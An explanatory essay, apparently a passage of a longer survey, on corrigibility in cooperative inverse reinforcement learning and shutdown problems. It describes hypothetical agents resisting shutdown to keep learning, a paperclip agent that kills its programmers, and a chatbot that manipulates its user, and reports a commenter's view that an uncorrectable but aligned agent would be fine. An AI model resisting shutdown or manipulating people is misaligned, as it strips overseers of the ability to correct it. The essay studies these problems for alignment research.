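In the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one of the post's contributors replied to Carey that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. He added that, as far as he knew, CIRL's designers had never claimed to solve the problem under Carey's assumptions. Their papers support him, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work, and Milli and colleagues considered it almost certain that a robot's model of human preferences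 would be wrong. The disagreement is therefore about how much protection a better CIRL agent could provide.

Small errors may be tolerable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that watches an expert whose behaviour fits a reward function slightly different from her real one. The learned reward function carries over to new settings about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. If the learner only misjudges how noisy the expert is, the damage grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small misjudgment does very little harm. A sign error, however, is a large mismatch, because reversing a set of reward weights moves them twice as far as setting them all to zero.

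For larger errors, the usual advice is to give the agent a prior that covers many possibilities. Carey's game is a good argument for this. Suppose the faulty robot also considers that θ might be −1. Its formula, 2 + 52θ, then gives −50, which is the true value of the risky path when the real θ is 1. The robot now has a hypothesis under which the order to shut down makes sense. If it believes the human orders a shutdown by mistake 0.3% of the time, it will obey her as long as its prior probability for θ = −1 is above about 0.17%.

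A robot can consider many hypotheses and still leave out the right one. If it considered every value of θ from 0 to a million, it would have infinitely many hypotheses, and carrying on would look better than stopping under all of them. Earlier assistance games had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, whereas the game in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10<sup>400</sup>. This is a large advance in what an assistant can compute, but the game draws the human's real goal from a predefined distribution, so the goal is never one that the designers left out.

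Other recent work on assistance games relaxes some of these assumptions and keeps others. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), an adversary may choose the human's preference in every round, even in response to earlier rounds, so the algorithms can't rely on an accurate prior. But the adversary must choose from a fixed list, and the paper assumes that the reward function that gives those preferences their meaning is correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sign error in that function. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that both players know the prior. It also excludes human actions that are extremely unlikely under every hypothesis, the ones most likely to reveal that all the hypotheses are wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also assumes a shared prior, but acknowledges that this is unlikely to hold in real applications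 and leaves the effect of the prior to later work.

CIRL's creators have also proposed treating the reward function itself as uncertain. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note that designers write a reward function with particular training scenarios in mind. Their robot therefore treats the written function as evidence about what the designers wanted in those scenarios, and plans cautiously when it meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain. This directly addresses one common mistake, forgetting a case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly aims to weaken learning where the programmed reward is likely to differ greatly from the true one.

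Neither kind of caution would help Carey's faulty robot if it were uncertain only about which of the two values θ takes. When θ is 1, the gap between its reward and the true one is 54 − (−50) = 104. But the robot's most pessimistic estimate is 2, which is still better than the safe path or stopping. For caution to help, the robot would have to be uncertain about the reward formula itself.

Extra features, the safeguard that Milli and colleagues favoured, have similar limits. In a small, discrete world, designers can give every state its own feature, so the learner can represent any pattern of rewards. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) points out that this doesn't work in continuous environments, where a learned reward is limited by the features the designers chose. In one of its tests, the true reward depends on products of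 two quantities, but the learner can represent only the square of each. A learner limited to squares can't represent that two things are harmful only in combination.

Carey doubted that any prior could be broad enough in practice. The agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and leave the agent able to learn whatever later turned out to be important. Even a prior that covered every possible reward function wouldn't fix some bugs, such as one that flips the sign of the result after the program has averaged over those functions correctly.

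An agent that can rewrite itself may narrow a prior that was initially broad. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that such an agent might discard concepts, such as consent or deception, that don't improve its score. Later corrections involving those concepts would look like noise to it, even though its ordinary behaviour still seemed fine. Their evidence so far consists of theory and a small synthetic study.

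### Noticing that nothing fits

An agent might not need the right hypothesis if it can tell that all of its hypotheses are wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) observes that robots which track their uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. The paper's robot arm also estimates how well its hypotheses can explain what a person does, and uses this estimate to adjust how it learns from her demonstrations and her pushes on the arm.

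Carey's faulty robot would fail such a check badly. When θ is 1, the human orders the safe path and then a shutdown. These are the best orders she could give under the correct reward function, but both are mistakes under every hypothesis the robot has. If she picks at random 0.9% of the time, the chance of her making both mistakes is 0.0045 × 0.003, or about 1 in 74,000.

The robot also has to respond correctly to the misfit. It could conclude that her orders are unreliable and give them less weight, which would be disastrous when she presses the shutdown button. Or it could conclude that its own model is unreliable and do as she says. Under the test that Milli and colleagues proposed, a robot whose model fits poorly during its trial period keeps obeying.

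Carey's counterexample to this test is a robot whose model fits the orders perfectly and is still wrong. In each round, the human chooses between a better action and a worse one. The robot's model treats the two as a single action, and whenever the robot chooses that action, it performs the worse one. During the trial period, the human keeps choosing the better action, which the robot records as the single action it predicted. The robot therefore passes the test, starts acting for itself and performs the worse action in every round from then on. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will ignore every later order to shut down, and it will have no evidence that anything is wrong.

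A good fit can also hide an error that involves no bug. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system learns a reward function from comparisons that reflect how good each situation is once its likely consequences are included. The learned function therefore rewards situations that are useful only for reaching others. In the paper's example, an agent moves from a starting state through a second state with a reward of −1 to a third with a reward of M, and then returns to the start. Suppose M is 10 and half of the agent's attempts to leave the starting state succeed. The best policy keeps moving and averages a reward of 2.25 per step. The learned reward function gives the second state a high score because it leads to the third, so the agent stays there and gets −1 at every step. Checking the fit would not reveal the error, because the learned function fits the comparisons as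 well as any could.

### A shutdown module that doesn't rely on the rest

Carey concluded that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the robot's way of classifying actions all being free of critical errors. He accepted that some part of the system has to work, but wanted that part to be a module small and simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The module would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. Even if the programmers had made large mistakes elsewhere, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his research, also said in *New paper*, its announcement of the work, that a system that learns its utility function still needs further lines of defence.

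Giving the robot an incentive to keep the override module is harder than building the override, which is the hard-coded stop from the third game. The later games show why. A gain of 0.01 was enough to make the faulty robot avoid the button, so the incentive to keep the module must exceed whatever the robot could gain by removing it, as measured by a reward function that may be wrong in unforeseen ways. Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system within CIRL but didn't describe one. Six years later, Carey and Everitt wrote that no algorithm yet gave a system an incentive to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples.

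In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi tries to supply the incentive by dividing the agent's utility into five separate parts, including deference to the human, access to the off switch, and the task reward. The task reward is bounded, and its weight is low enough that no amount of it can make up for a loss of deference. A sign error confined to the task reward shouldn't lead the agent to disobey, because neither 2 nor 54 would outweigh that loss.

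The design still depends on other parts of the agent's model. Nayebi counts the switch as working if the system would enter an "off" state after the agent waits and is then ordered to switch off. An agent that has to predict this could get it wrong. A robot like the one in Carey's last example, which confuses shutting down with some other action, might conclude that a useless switch works.

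## What happens to deference once the agent has learned

A CIRL agent defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. As the agent learns, that reason weakens and may eventually disappear. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out this objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. He argues that a *fully updated* agent, which has learned everything it can about its goal, has no more reason to accept shutdown than an agent with a fixed goal. He also argues that an agent that expects to become fully updated may start resisting shutdown long before then.

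Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer sequences of decisions, in which this could happen, to future work.

### Five options and a reason to stop

Yudkowsky starts with the case for uncertainty. An agent believes that one of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ or $U_3$, is the true one, and gives each a probability of 1/3. The example assumes that no single outcome is nearly optimal for all three, because otherwise the agent could aim for that outcome. The agent also believes that if $U_i$ is the true function, people left to themselves will pursue a goal $V_i$ of their own and achieve something fairly good according to $U_i$.

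Suppose the agent comes to favour $U_1$ and starts to act on it, and then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. They would hardly do that if $U_1$ were right, so the agent rules it out and gives $U_2$ and $U_3$ a probability of 1/2 each. It has five policies to choose from:

- π<sub>1</sub>: go on optimising $U_1$.
- π<sub>2</sub>: switch to $U_2$.
- π<sub>3</sub>: switch to $U_3$.
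- π<sub>4</sub>: optimise the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$.
- π<sub>5</sub>: shut down and let people pursue whatever they actually value.

The choice comes down to π<sub>4</sub> or π<sub>5</sub>, because π<sub>4</sub> is by definition the best the agent can do by acting on its current beliefs. Let $u_\Delta$ be the outcome of π<sub>4</sub>, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the outcomes people would reach without the agent if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were true. The agent prefers to shut down if

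$$0.5\,U_2(u_\Delta) + 0.5\,U_3(u_\Delta) \;<\; 0.5\,U_2(v_2) + 0.5\,U_3(v_3)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the best achievable outcome scores 1 under each function. If the agent commits to $U_2$ or $U_3$, it scores 1 if it guesses right and 0 if it guesses wrong, or 0.5 on average. Suppose also that the compromise scores 0.6 and human control scores 0.8. The agent then shuts down. It is better than people at optimising and would score 1 if it knew the true function, but people do better here because they pursue the true function.

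This works only if the possible goals are hard to combine. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an agent for which $U_2$ counts paperclips and $U_3$ counts staples. A universe filled with half paperclips and half staples would probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do, so this agent wouldn't defer to people.

A longer list of possible goals makes deference easier, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Suppose there are a thousand equally likely goals with nothing in common. Whether the agent picks one or divides its resources equally among them, it can expect to achieve only 0.1% of the best possible outcome. People who achieved even 1% would do ten times better.

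### The sixth option

Yudkowsky then adds π<sub>6</sub>, in which the agent avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as it can about the true function, and optimises the result.

Suppose the agent in the example expects further observation to identify the true function seven times out of eight. It scores 1 if it identifies the function and 0.6 if it has to fall back on the compromise. This plan is worth 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.95, more than the 0.8 it expects from human control, so the agent that was willing to shut down now prefers to stay on.

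With these numbers, the agent resists whenever it thinks it has a better than even chance of identifying the true function. If it could also agree to shut down later, after failing to learn, its fallback would be worth 0.8 instead of 0.6. Any chance of learning would then justify staying on, provided the delay did no harm. The value of evidence that does no harm to gather, which led the off-switch robot to wait for the human's decision, here gives the agent a reason to put off shutdown.

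An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare 0.6 with 0.8 and shut down. But an agent that maximises expected utility compares whole plans, and the plan worth 0.95 begins with staying on, so it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure what people want. It can't predict which function it will settle on, but it can predict that it will want to be running when it does. Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee this, a sufficiently intelligent agent can too, and will act accordingly from the start. He thinks reasoning at a high human level, or perhaps even lower, would be enough.

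The robot in the 100-round game from *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* stayed on for a similar reason, and letting the human tell it to wait solved the problem there. That remedy doesn't work so easily here, because the agent believes that people would be better off if it stayed on, whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is true. If they could tell it to wait but told it to shut down instead, it would conclude that they had made a mistake.

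### Hiding the answer from the agent

Designers might try to block the sixth option by making the agent believe that it can never find out which function is true. Yudkowsky argues that this also undermines the agent's reason to defer.

In the example, human control scores 0.8 because people do one thing if $U_2$ is true and something else if $U_3$ is true. An agent that believes this can learn which is true by watching them. Suppose the designers instead make it believe that people would behave the same way in both cases. Human control would then still score 0.8 only if that behaviour scored well under both functions. If it did, the agent could probably find a compromise that scored at least as well, rather than only 0.6. Either way, the agent has no reason to prefer shutdown.

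The designers could also make the agent's uncertainty unrelated to anything people do. In that case, the agent has no reason to think that they know better. Once it has collected all the evidence it can, it averages over whatever uncertainty remains and acts on the average:

$$U_\Delta = \sum_i P(i)\,U_i$$

This is an ordinary fixed utility function, so an agent can be very unsure about its goal and still behave exactly like one that is certain.

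The LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* concludes that people who rely on an agent's uncertainty to make it cautious should rely on its *expected information gain* instead. If $P_t$ is the agent's belief about its utility function now and $P_{t+m}$ its belief m steps later, the expected information gain is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{t+m}\,\|\,P_t)\right]$$

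$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. An agent that is evenly split between two functions and expects to learn the truth has an expected gain of one bit. If it is 90% sure of one of them, the expected gain is about 0.47 bits. If it is evenly split but expects to learn nothing, the expected gain is zero, even though its uncertainty is at its maximum. According to the post, an agent's expected gain from following its own policy falls to zero fairly quickly.

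### Where the learning leads

Whether this is dangerous depends on what the agent ends up believing. Yudkowsky uses T for the utility function the agent would arrive at after updating on all the evidence it could reasonably obtain, and V for what people really value.

If T is close to V, the agent's resistance is harmless, because after refusing to shut down it does what people want, and does it better than they could. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that if designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to V, they could tell the agent to improve itself as fast as it liked. People would still want it to be careful while it was learning, but it would work that out from facts about how fragile the world is.

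If T is far from V, the agent has the same incentives as an agent designed with T as a fixed goal. It will resist shutdown. It will also resist changes to its learning rule, because a different rule would lead it to an objective other than T. One participant in the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* said that a CIRL agent lets people correct its beliefs about the objective but not the way it forms those beliefs. He wanted an agent that would accept correction at every level, and doubted that repairing CIRL was a good way to get one.

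In an example of the harmful case from Alexander's essay, an agent thinks that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but it isn't sure which colour that is. When its programmers try to shut it down, they point out that people left in charge would probably make plenty of things in the right colour. The agent asks what the colour is. They tell it red, so it kills them and makes red paperclips. Their answer was honest and the agent understood it correctly, but colour was the only thing it was unsure about, so it had nothing more to learn from them.

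The agent can't tell the harmless case from the harmful one by repeating the calculation. In both, it scores human control at 0.8 and further learning at 0.95. In the harmful case, those scores come from functions that leave out most of what people care about, so the plan the agent rates at 0.95 could be worthless or much worse.

Learning also brings the agent closer to knowing the human's values, as condition 1 of Carey and Everitt's Proposition 18 requires, but it removes the uncertainty that their other kind of guarantee, Theorem 10, relies on for obedience.

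### Is refusing shutdown a failure?

Ivan Vendrov has replied that the worked example doesn't count against uncertainty, and the numbers support this. The example assumes that one of the agent's candidate functions is the true one, so people can expect to get 0.95 if the agent stays on and 0.15 less if it is shut down. An agent that accepted shutdown here would be easier to control but would serve them less well.

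Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore also requires that none of the agent's candidates is close to the truth. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that the real dispute is whether uncertainty removes the need to specify value learning correctly. If it doesn't, designers still have to get the prior and the model of human behaviour right, and an agent built on the wrong ones won't let them correct the mistake.

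Rohin Shah takes a similar view of the argument but is less worried by it. Here too, he expects trouble only if the agent's beliefs about the reward are wrong. He argues that well before it ran out of things to learn, an agent with reasonable beliefs would have learned that people dislike being killed and like being happy. Anyone worried by the argument has to think that nobody can write down even a reasonable prior, which Shah calls quite a strong claim.

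In the discussion of *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one commenter who didn't find the problem compelling said the resulting agent would be "aligned but not corrigible". It would prevent people from shutting it down, which the commenter thought would be fine, provided the other obstacles to building it were gone. The participants also suggested that such an agent wouldn't need to know the best possible policy by the time it stopped learning. A household robot that never works out the ideal cleaning schedule is still useful if it cleans fairly regularly.

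### Russell's answer and Yudkowsky's reply

Alexander sent his essay to Russell and Yudkowsky and published part of their exchange. Russell objected that the paperclip agent is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal other than paperclips in one of three colours. He said a properly designed agent would start from a weak prior and converge gradually, while acting cautiously, asking permission and continuing to observe.

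Yudkowsky replied that an agent can stop asking before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking for it, and it can foresee reaching that point. He is concerned about where the average of its beliefs will lie by then. He thinks that for any learning rule anyone knows how to state, the average will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

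Russell also applied the off-switch game to the sixth option. In his reading, the robot proposes to do nothing and keep observing. If it isn't sure that people would allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask first. If the action is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with the robot carrying on.

This answer is convincing while the agent is only observing, but less so once the agent acts on what it has learned. By then it may be able to predict that people will object, so it learns nothing new when they do. If it believes that people object only to things that are bad for them, the prediction alone is enough to stop it. But if it has learned to attribute some objections to fear or confusion, it may have decided in advance to ignore this one.

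The two men also disagreed about small errors. Russell considered a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, meaning that people get at least 99.9% of the utility they would get from an agent with the true function. He pointed out that people would probably still do far better than they could unaided. Alexander had said that an agent whose goal was only 0.1% wrong would still resist being turned off. Both claims can be true, because Russell measures the error by its effect on people, so an error that is small by his measure can't do much harm, while one that is small in other ways can. For example, an agent might correctly value 999 of the thousand things people need but give no weight to breathable air. Carey's sign error was also a tiny mistake in the code.

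Russell's strongest point may be about learning itself. Alexander had written that designers who can't specify human values, and instead specify a rule for learning them, have only moved the problem up a level. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where someone who can't do it in their head makes real progress by writing down an algorithm and proving it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, and that finding one would be progress towards an AI that people never need to stop. But it wouldn't bring them closer to an AI they can stop, because if the rule turned out to be wrong, the agent would still defend the values it had learned.

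They also differed on whether anyone could build such an agent yet. Alexander had argued that deep learning has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about a goal. Russell replied that this isn't true of AI in general, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that people can program more directly. Yudkowsky granted that researchers can train systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, but said they don't know how to make such a system care about real paperclips rather than, say, a webcam image of paperclips.

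### Leaving room for surprises

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that the agent should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with fairly simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly. The list might end in a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. This would protect the paperclip agent, because it would eventually notice that people do many things unrelated to paperclips.

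Shah thinks the approach could work in principle. But it may take too much computation, and he isn't sure how it would handle people whose preferences change. Even unlimited evidence might not be enough, because evidence separates two hypotheses only if they predict different behaviour. Suppose the agent starts by giving the true account of someone's values a probability of 1% and a false account 99%. If both predict her behaviour equally well, the agent will stay 99% sure of the false one, however long it watches her.

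Some defenders of value learning reject the demand for unlimited deference. They say it would require a rational agent to let people change its mind forever without ever concluding that they are confused or lying. They argue that no good reasoner could do that, so an agent isn't defective for failing to. In their view, people can reasonably ask the agent to listen when they have a good reason to correct it. If people desperately try to shut it down and its model had given that almost no probability, it should look for new hypotheses that fit both the old evidence and the new.

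This is a sensible description of what people want from an agent, and a much less extreme demand than "defer forever". But an agent that only updates the probabilities of a fixed set of hypotheses won't behave this way, so designers would have to build in the ability to invent new ones. Like the test that Milli and colleagues proposed, this approach also fails if a wrong model correctly predicts what people do, including that they will reach for the off switch when frightened.

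### How much a request should change the agent's mind

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends deference by arguing that people's attempts to interfere are credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if they can say how worried they are. An agent that would otherwise prefer to keep running might then prefer to stop. He compares it to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but no longer prefers to eat it once he has told it to drop it, and so drops it.

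Suppose carrying on is worth 1 to an agent if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to catastrophe, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, carrying on is worth about 0.9, so it prefers to carry on. Then people ask it to stop. If the agent thinks such a request is 1,000 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when nothing is wrong, its estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to about 9%. Carrying on is then worth about −90, so the agent stops. But if it thinks the request is only twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming, carrying on is still worth about 0.8, and the agent carries on. With these payoffs, the request changes the agent's decision only if the agent thinks it is at least about ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when nothing is wrong.

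A theorem of Thornley's implies that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better by staying on. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. He argues that anyone who thinks the agent would keep resisting after an emphatic request has to defend the assumption that it is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He grants that it would be hard to make an agent that always does what people want, but he thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do so is still very different from one that ignores an urgent warning and causes an existential catastrophe.

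Yudkowsky anticipates part of this reply in his article. He asks why an agent that has seen people approach the button wouldn't update on that and then trust its updated beliefs. The agent in the example with three functions does exactly this. When it sees the programmers approach, it becomes convinced that $U_1$ is wrong, but it still prefers to stay on and find out which of the other functions is right. A request can make the agent abandon its current plan without persuading it that its whole way of reasoning about human values is unreliable.

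Yudkowsky suggests that would require the agent to have some belief about its own flaws that survives further reflection. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells someone that he will be waiting for them in whichever city they choose, Damascus or Aleppo. The agent would similarly have to believe that however it reasons about its values, even after taking this belief into account, it will reach the wrong answer unless the answer is to shut down. Yudkowsky offers this as a direction for research and doesn't claim to know how to build such an agent.

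### What the dispute turns on

The two sides agree that an agent with a fixed goal will usually resist shutdown, and that an agent which has correctly learned what people want can safely run without an off switch. They also agree that it is easier to specify a way of learning human values than to write the values down. Alexander declined to say who was right, but he thought the disagreement turned on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. If it can, Yudkowsky's arguments succeed; otherwise Russell's do.

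Designers can reasonably want an off switch that works after the agent has finished learning, even if they aren't sure that Yudkowsky is right. In the running example, suppose that a fully updated agent with the right values is worth 0.95 to people, one with the wrong values is worth nothing, and human control is worth 0.8. People should then prefer an agent that accepts shutdown if they think the chance of wrong values is above about 16%. If an agent with the wrong values would instead do harm valued at −100, the threshold falls to about 0.15%. Russell's case for a good prior would have to be very strong to justify an estimate below that.

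## Acting on a person's values versus being under their control

People want an off switch so that they can overrule an agent no matter what it has concluded about them. An agent can be shutdown aligned without letting them do this. For example, the "manipulate and invert" chat-bot gives its user as much expected utility as any policy could, but it never does what she asks.

Carey and Everitt suggest testing whether a person is really in control by asking whether the agent would still obey her if she changed her mind. They took the idea from Alexander Turner, who named the property *non-obstruction* in 2020 and proposed that it is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems.

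### Changing her mind

To apply the test, keep the agent's policy fixed and change the human. Replace her utility function with a new one, $g^U$, and the rule by which she makes requests with a new rule, $g^H$, which describes how she would behave with those values. The policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such changes if, after each of them, she does at least as well with the agent as she would if it shut down:

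$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{g^H,\,g^U}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{g^H,\,g^U}[U_{S=0}]$$

An agent whose fixed policy is to do what a person asks can still act differently when her values change, because she can then ask for different things.

The table shows the test applied to two of the chat-bot's policies, with the user's expected utility after each change. Shutting down would have an expected utility of 0 in every row.

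| Change in the user | Respect and obey | Manipulate and invert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Her tastes reverse, and her requests reverse with them | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| She sees through the manipulation and asks for what she wants | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| She wants only to be obeyed | 1 | −1 |

The manipulating bot still does what the user wants if her tastes reverse, because it gets her to request the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she requests. It fails if the manipulation stops working, because she then asks it to stop exactly when she dislikes the conversation, and it still does the opposite. It therefore continues conversations she dislikes and stops ones she likes.

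The example of the user who wants only to be obeyed comes from Carey and Everitt. Suppose she gets 1 if the bot does as she asks and −1 if it doesn't. A bot that always does the opposite of what she asks gives her −1 every time. Shutting down would match her request half the time, for an average of 0. The bot is shutdown aligned under her original values but obstructive under these new ones, which proves Proposition 15, that shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction.

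Someone who is sure that the bot has the right model of its user may not find this troubling, since the bot serves the user perfectly well as she is. The other rows matter to people who think the model might be wrong, or the user might change in a way it doesn't cover.

### What non-obstruction requires

A change of values could also leave the human needing a shutdown without noticing, and then even a perfectly obedient agent would harm her. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only *vigilance-preserving* changes, which leave her vigilant in every case where she was vigilant before. All the changes in the table qualify. According to their Theorem 14, a policy passes the test for every such change exactly when it is obedient and keeps her vigilant.

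One direction follows from the argument that shutdown instructable policies are beneficial. Obedience concerns what the agent does when somebody sets the request to "stop", and the person's new values and new way of making requests don't affect that. So the agent is still obedient after the change, and the person is still vigilant by assumption. By that argument, she then does at least as well as she would under shutdown.

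For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a change that makes any lapse by the agent harm the person. If the agent would disobey in some situation, they suppose that she comes to ask for a shutdown in exactly that situation and loses an amount α whenever the agent ignores her request. If the agent sometimes leaves her unaware that she should ask, they apply the loss in those cases. They can make α large enough that she is always worse off than she would be under shutdown.

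The theorem explains why the paper's definition of obedience covers requests that would never normally occur. If a bot has no working stop function and a contented user later tires of the conversation, she will ask it to stop and it will keep talking.

Carey and Everitt also considered the possibility that shutdown aligned agents are non-obstructive for some other class of changes. If so, shutdown instructable agents would be non-obstructive for that class too, because they are themselves shutdown aligned. Instructability therefore protects people against strictly more changes than alignment does.

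Non-obstruction doesn't require the agent to be cautious, so an agent can still pass after making its own shutdown too harmful. It passes because Carey and Everitt compare the outcome under the agent with the outcome of shutting it down. Turner originally compared it with the outcome of never having switched the agent on, and an agent that made itself indispensable in this way would fail that test.

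The other gap comes from the restriction to vigilance-preserving changes. A user who has always been happy with an agent counts as vigilant even if she has never paid attention to it, because she never had a reason to ask for a shutdown. If her values change and she doesn't notice that the agent has become harmful, the theorem doesn't apply. This seems a likely way for people to lose control of a system that has worked well for them for years.

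### When alignment might lead to obedience

In some circumstances, the only way to be shutdown aligned is to let the human give an accurate instruction and then follow it. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 tries to identify these circumstances. It states that a shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it has four properties:

- **No indiscriminate shutdown.** The agent doesn't always shut down: $P^{\pi}(S=0) \neq 1$.
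- **Control.** Its second decision determines whether it shuts down: $P^{\pi}(D_2 = S) = 1$.
- **Uncertainty.** It is uncertain about the human's values, in a sense that a formula makes precise.
- **Caution.** Shutting it down would leave her at the neutral level or above: $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

The uncertainty property has to hold for every policy π and every observation $pa^{D_2}$ that the agent might have when it makes its second decision. Written as the proof uses it, the property is

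$$P^{\pi}(C \neq 0 \lor H = 0) > 0 \;\land\; P(pa^{D_2}) > 0 \;\implies\; P\big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid Pa^H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid Pa^H] \;\big|\; pa^{D_2}\big) > 0$$

where C ≠ 0 means that she is not vigilant. Carey and Everitt put this into words as follows: if the human either isn't vigilant or requests shutdown, then shutdown may be the option she would prefer.

The intuition is sound. Suppose an agent is guaranteed to stop whenever continuing would be worse for a person, given what she can observe. If she asks it to stop and it can't rule out that this is such a case, it has to do as she asks, because it can't tell the cases where it must stop from the others.

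But the formula and the description in words give different conditions. The rest of this comparison is independent analysis that is not in Carey and Everitt's paper.

#### The formula taken literally

The description concerns the situations in which she asks for a shutdown. The formula is much stricter: if there is any chance that she will ask, the agent must have some doubt after *every* observation, including those in which she has just told it to go on. The "respect and obey" chat-bot doesn't meet this requirement, because when its user asks it to continue, it knows that she likes the conversation, and the probability that a shutdown would be better for her is zero.

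Suppose some shutdown aligned policy satisfies the formula and there is some chance of a request. Then, whatever the agent observes, going on might be worse for her than stopping. By the reasoning above, the agent must stop after every observation, which the ban on indiscriminate shutdown rules out. So the theorem covers only agents that nobody ever asks to stop, and they obey every request only because they receive none.

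The proof in the paper's appendix has the same consequence. It assumes that a policy either fails to ensure vigilance or disobeys a request, and concludes that the policy isn't aligned. The only fact it uses about disobedience is that disobedience involves a request, so the same steps would "show" that a perfectly obedient agent isn't aligned if somebody sometimes asks it to stop.

#### Knowledge and uncertainty together

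Proposition 18 requires a CIRL agent to know the human's values when it makes its second decision (condition 1) and to know what she observes (condition 4). An agent that knows both also knows whether going on would be worse for her, given what she can see. The probability in the uncertainty property is therefore either 0 or 1, so it is above zero only if it is 1.

Read literally, the formula is compatible with this knowledge only if the human is always vigilant and never asks for a shutdown. Carey and Everitt suggest that Proposition 18 and Theorem 10 together explain how CIRL can lead to shutdown instructability. On the literal reading, their explanation applies only where the off switch is never used.

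The description in words works better if we apply it to one policy at a time, because it then correctly separates the obedient policy from the disobedient one. Combined with full knowledge, it requires that whenever she asks for a shutdown, she would be better off with one. "Respect and obey" meets that requirement, because only users who dislike the conversation ask the bot to stop. "Manipulate and invert" fails it, because everyone who asks that bot to stop likes the conversation. However, the condition no longer involves uncertainty. It now bans needless requests, which is essentially condition 3 of Proposition 18.

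Real uncertainty about what the user wants creates a different problem. Suppose that 90% of users like the conversation, but a fifth of them ask the bot to stop by mistake. The other 10% dislike the conversation, and all of them ask the bot to stop. After a request, the chance that the user dislikes the conversation is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%. A shutdown aligned bot has to stop, because it must never carry on with a user who dislikes the conversation. A CIRL bot calculates that going on is worth 0.643 − 0.357, or about 0.29, so it carries on and is neither shutdown aligned nor obedient.

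Uncertainty makes an agent obey only if the agent is already committed to stopping for everyone who needs it to stop. A CIRL agent maximises an average and has no such commitment, and here its uncertainty about the user is why it is misaligned.

### Three preferences and two kinds of manipulation

In Carey and Everitt's Example 26, a policy can look aligned to the agent and still go wrong. An operator is equally likely to want the agent to stop (0), do task 1 or do task 2, and she tells it which. If the agent leaves her alone, she reports her preference accurately. If it manipulates her, her report shifts, which can be modelled in two ways.

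In model A, manipulation adds 1 to her report, and in model B it adds 2. The numbers wrap around, so 3 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 1. The paper's text describes the operator in model B as always reporting accurately, but its figure shows the shift of 2, and only the figure is consistent with the policy that the paper gives as best for her.

An agent that knows the shift can undo it under either model. If it believes model A, it manipulates her and adds 2 to what she reports to recover the original number. An operator who wants task 2 asks the agent to stop, but the agent does task 2. If model B is true, the same operator asks for task 1, but the agent stops.

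The agent manipulates the operator because manipulation itself brings a small benefit. Carey and Everitt report that the CIRL agent gets an expected utility above 2/3 if the model it favours is right, and −2/3 if the other model is right. An agent that does not manipulate the operator and does as she asks gets 2/3 in both cases.

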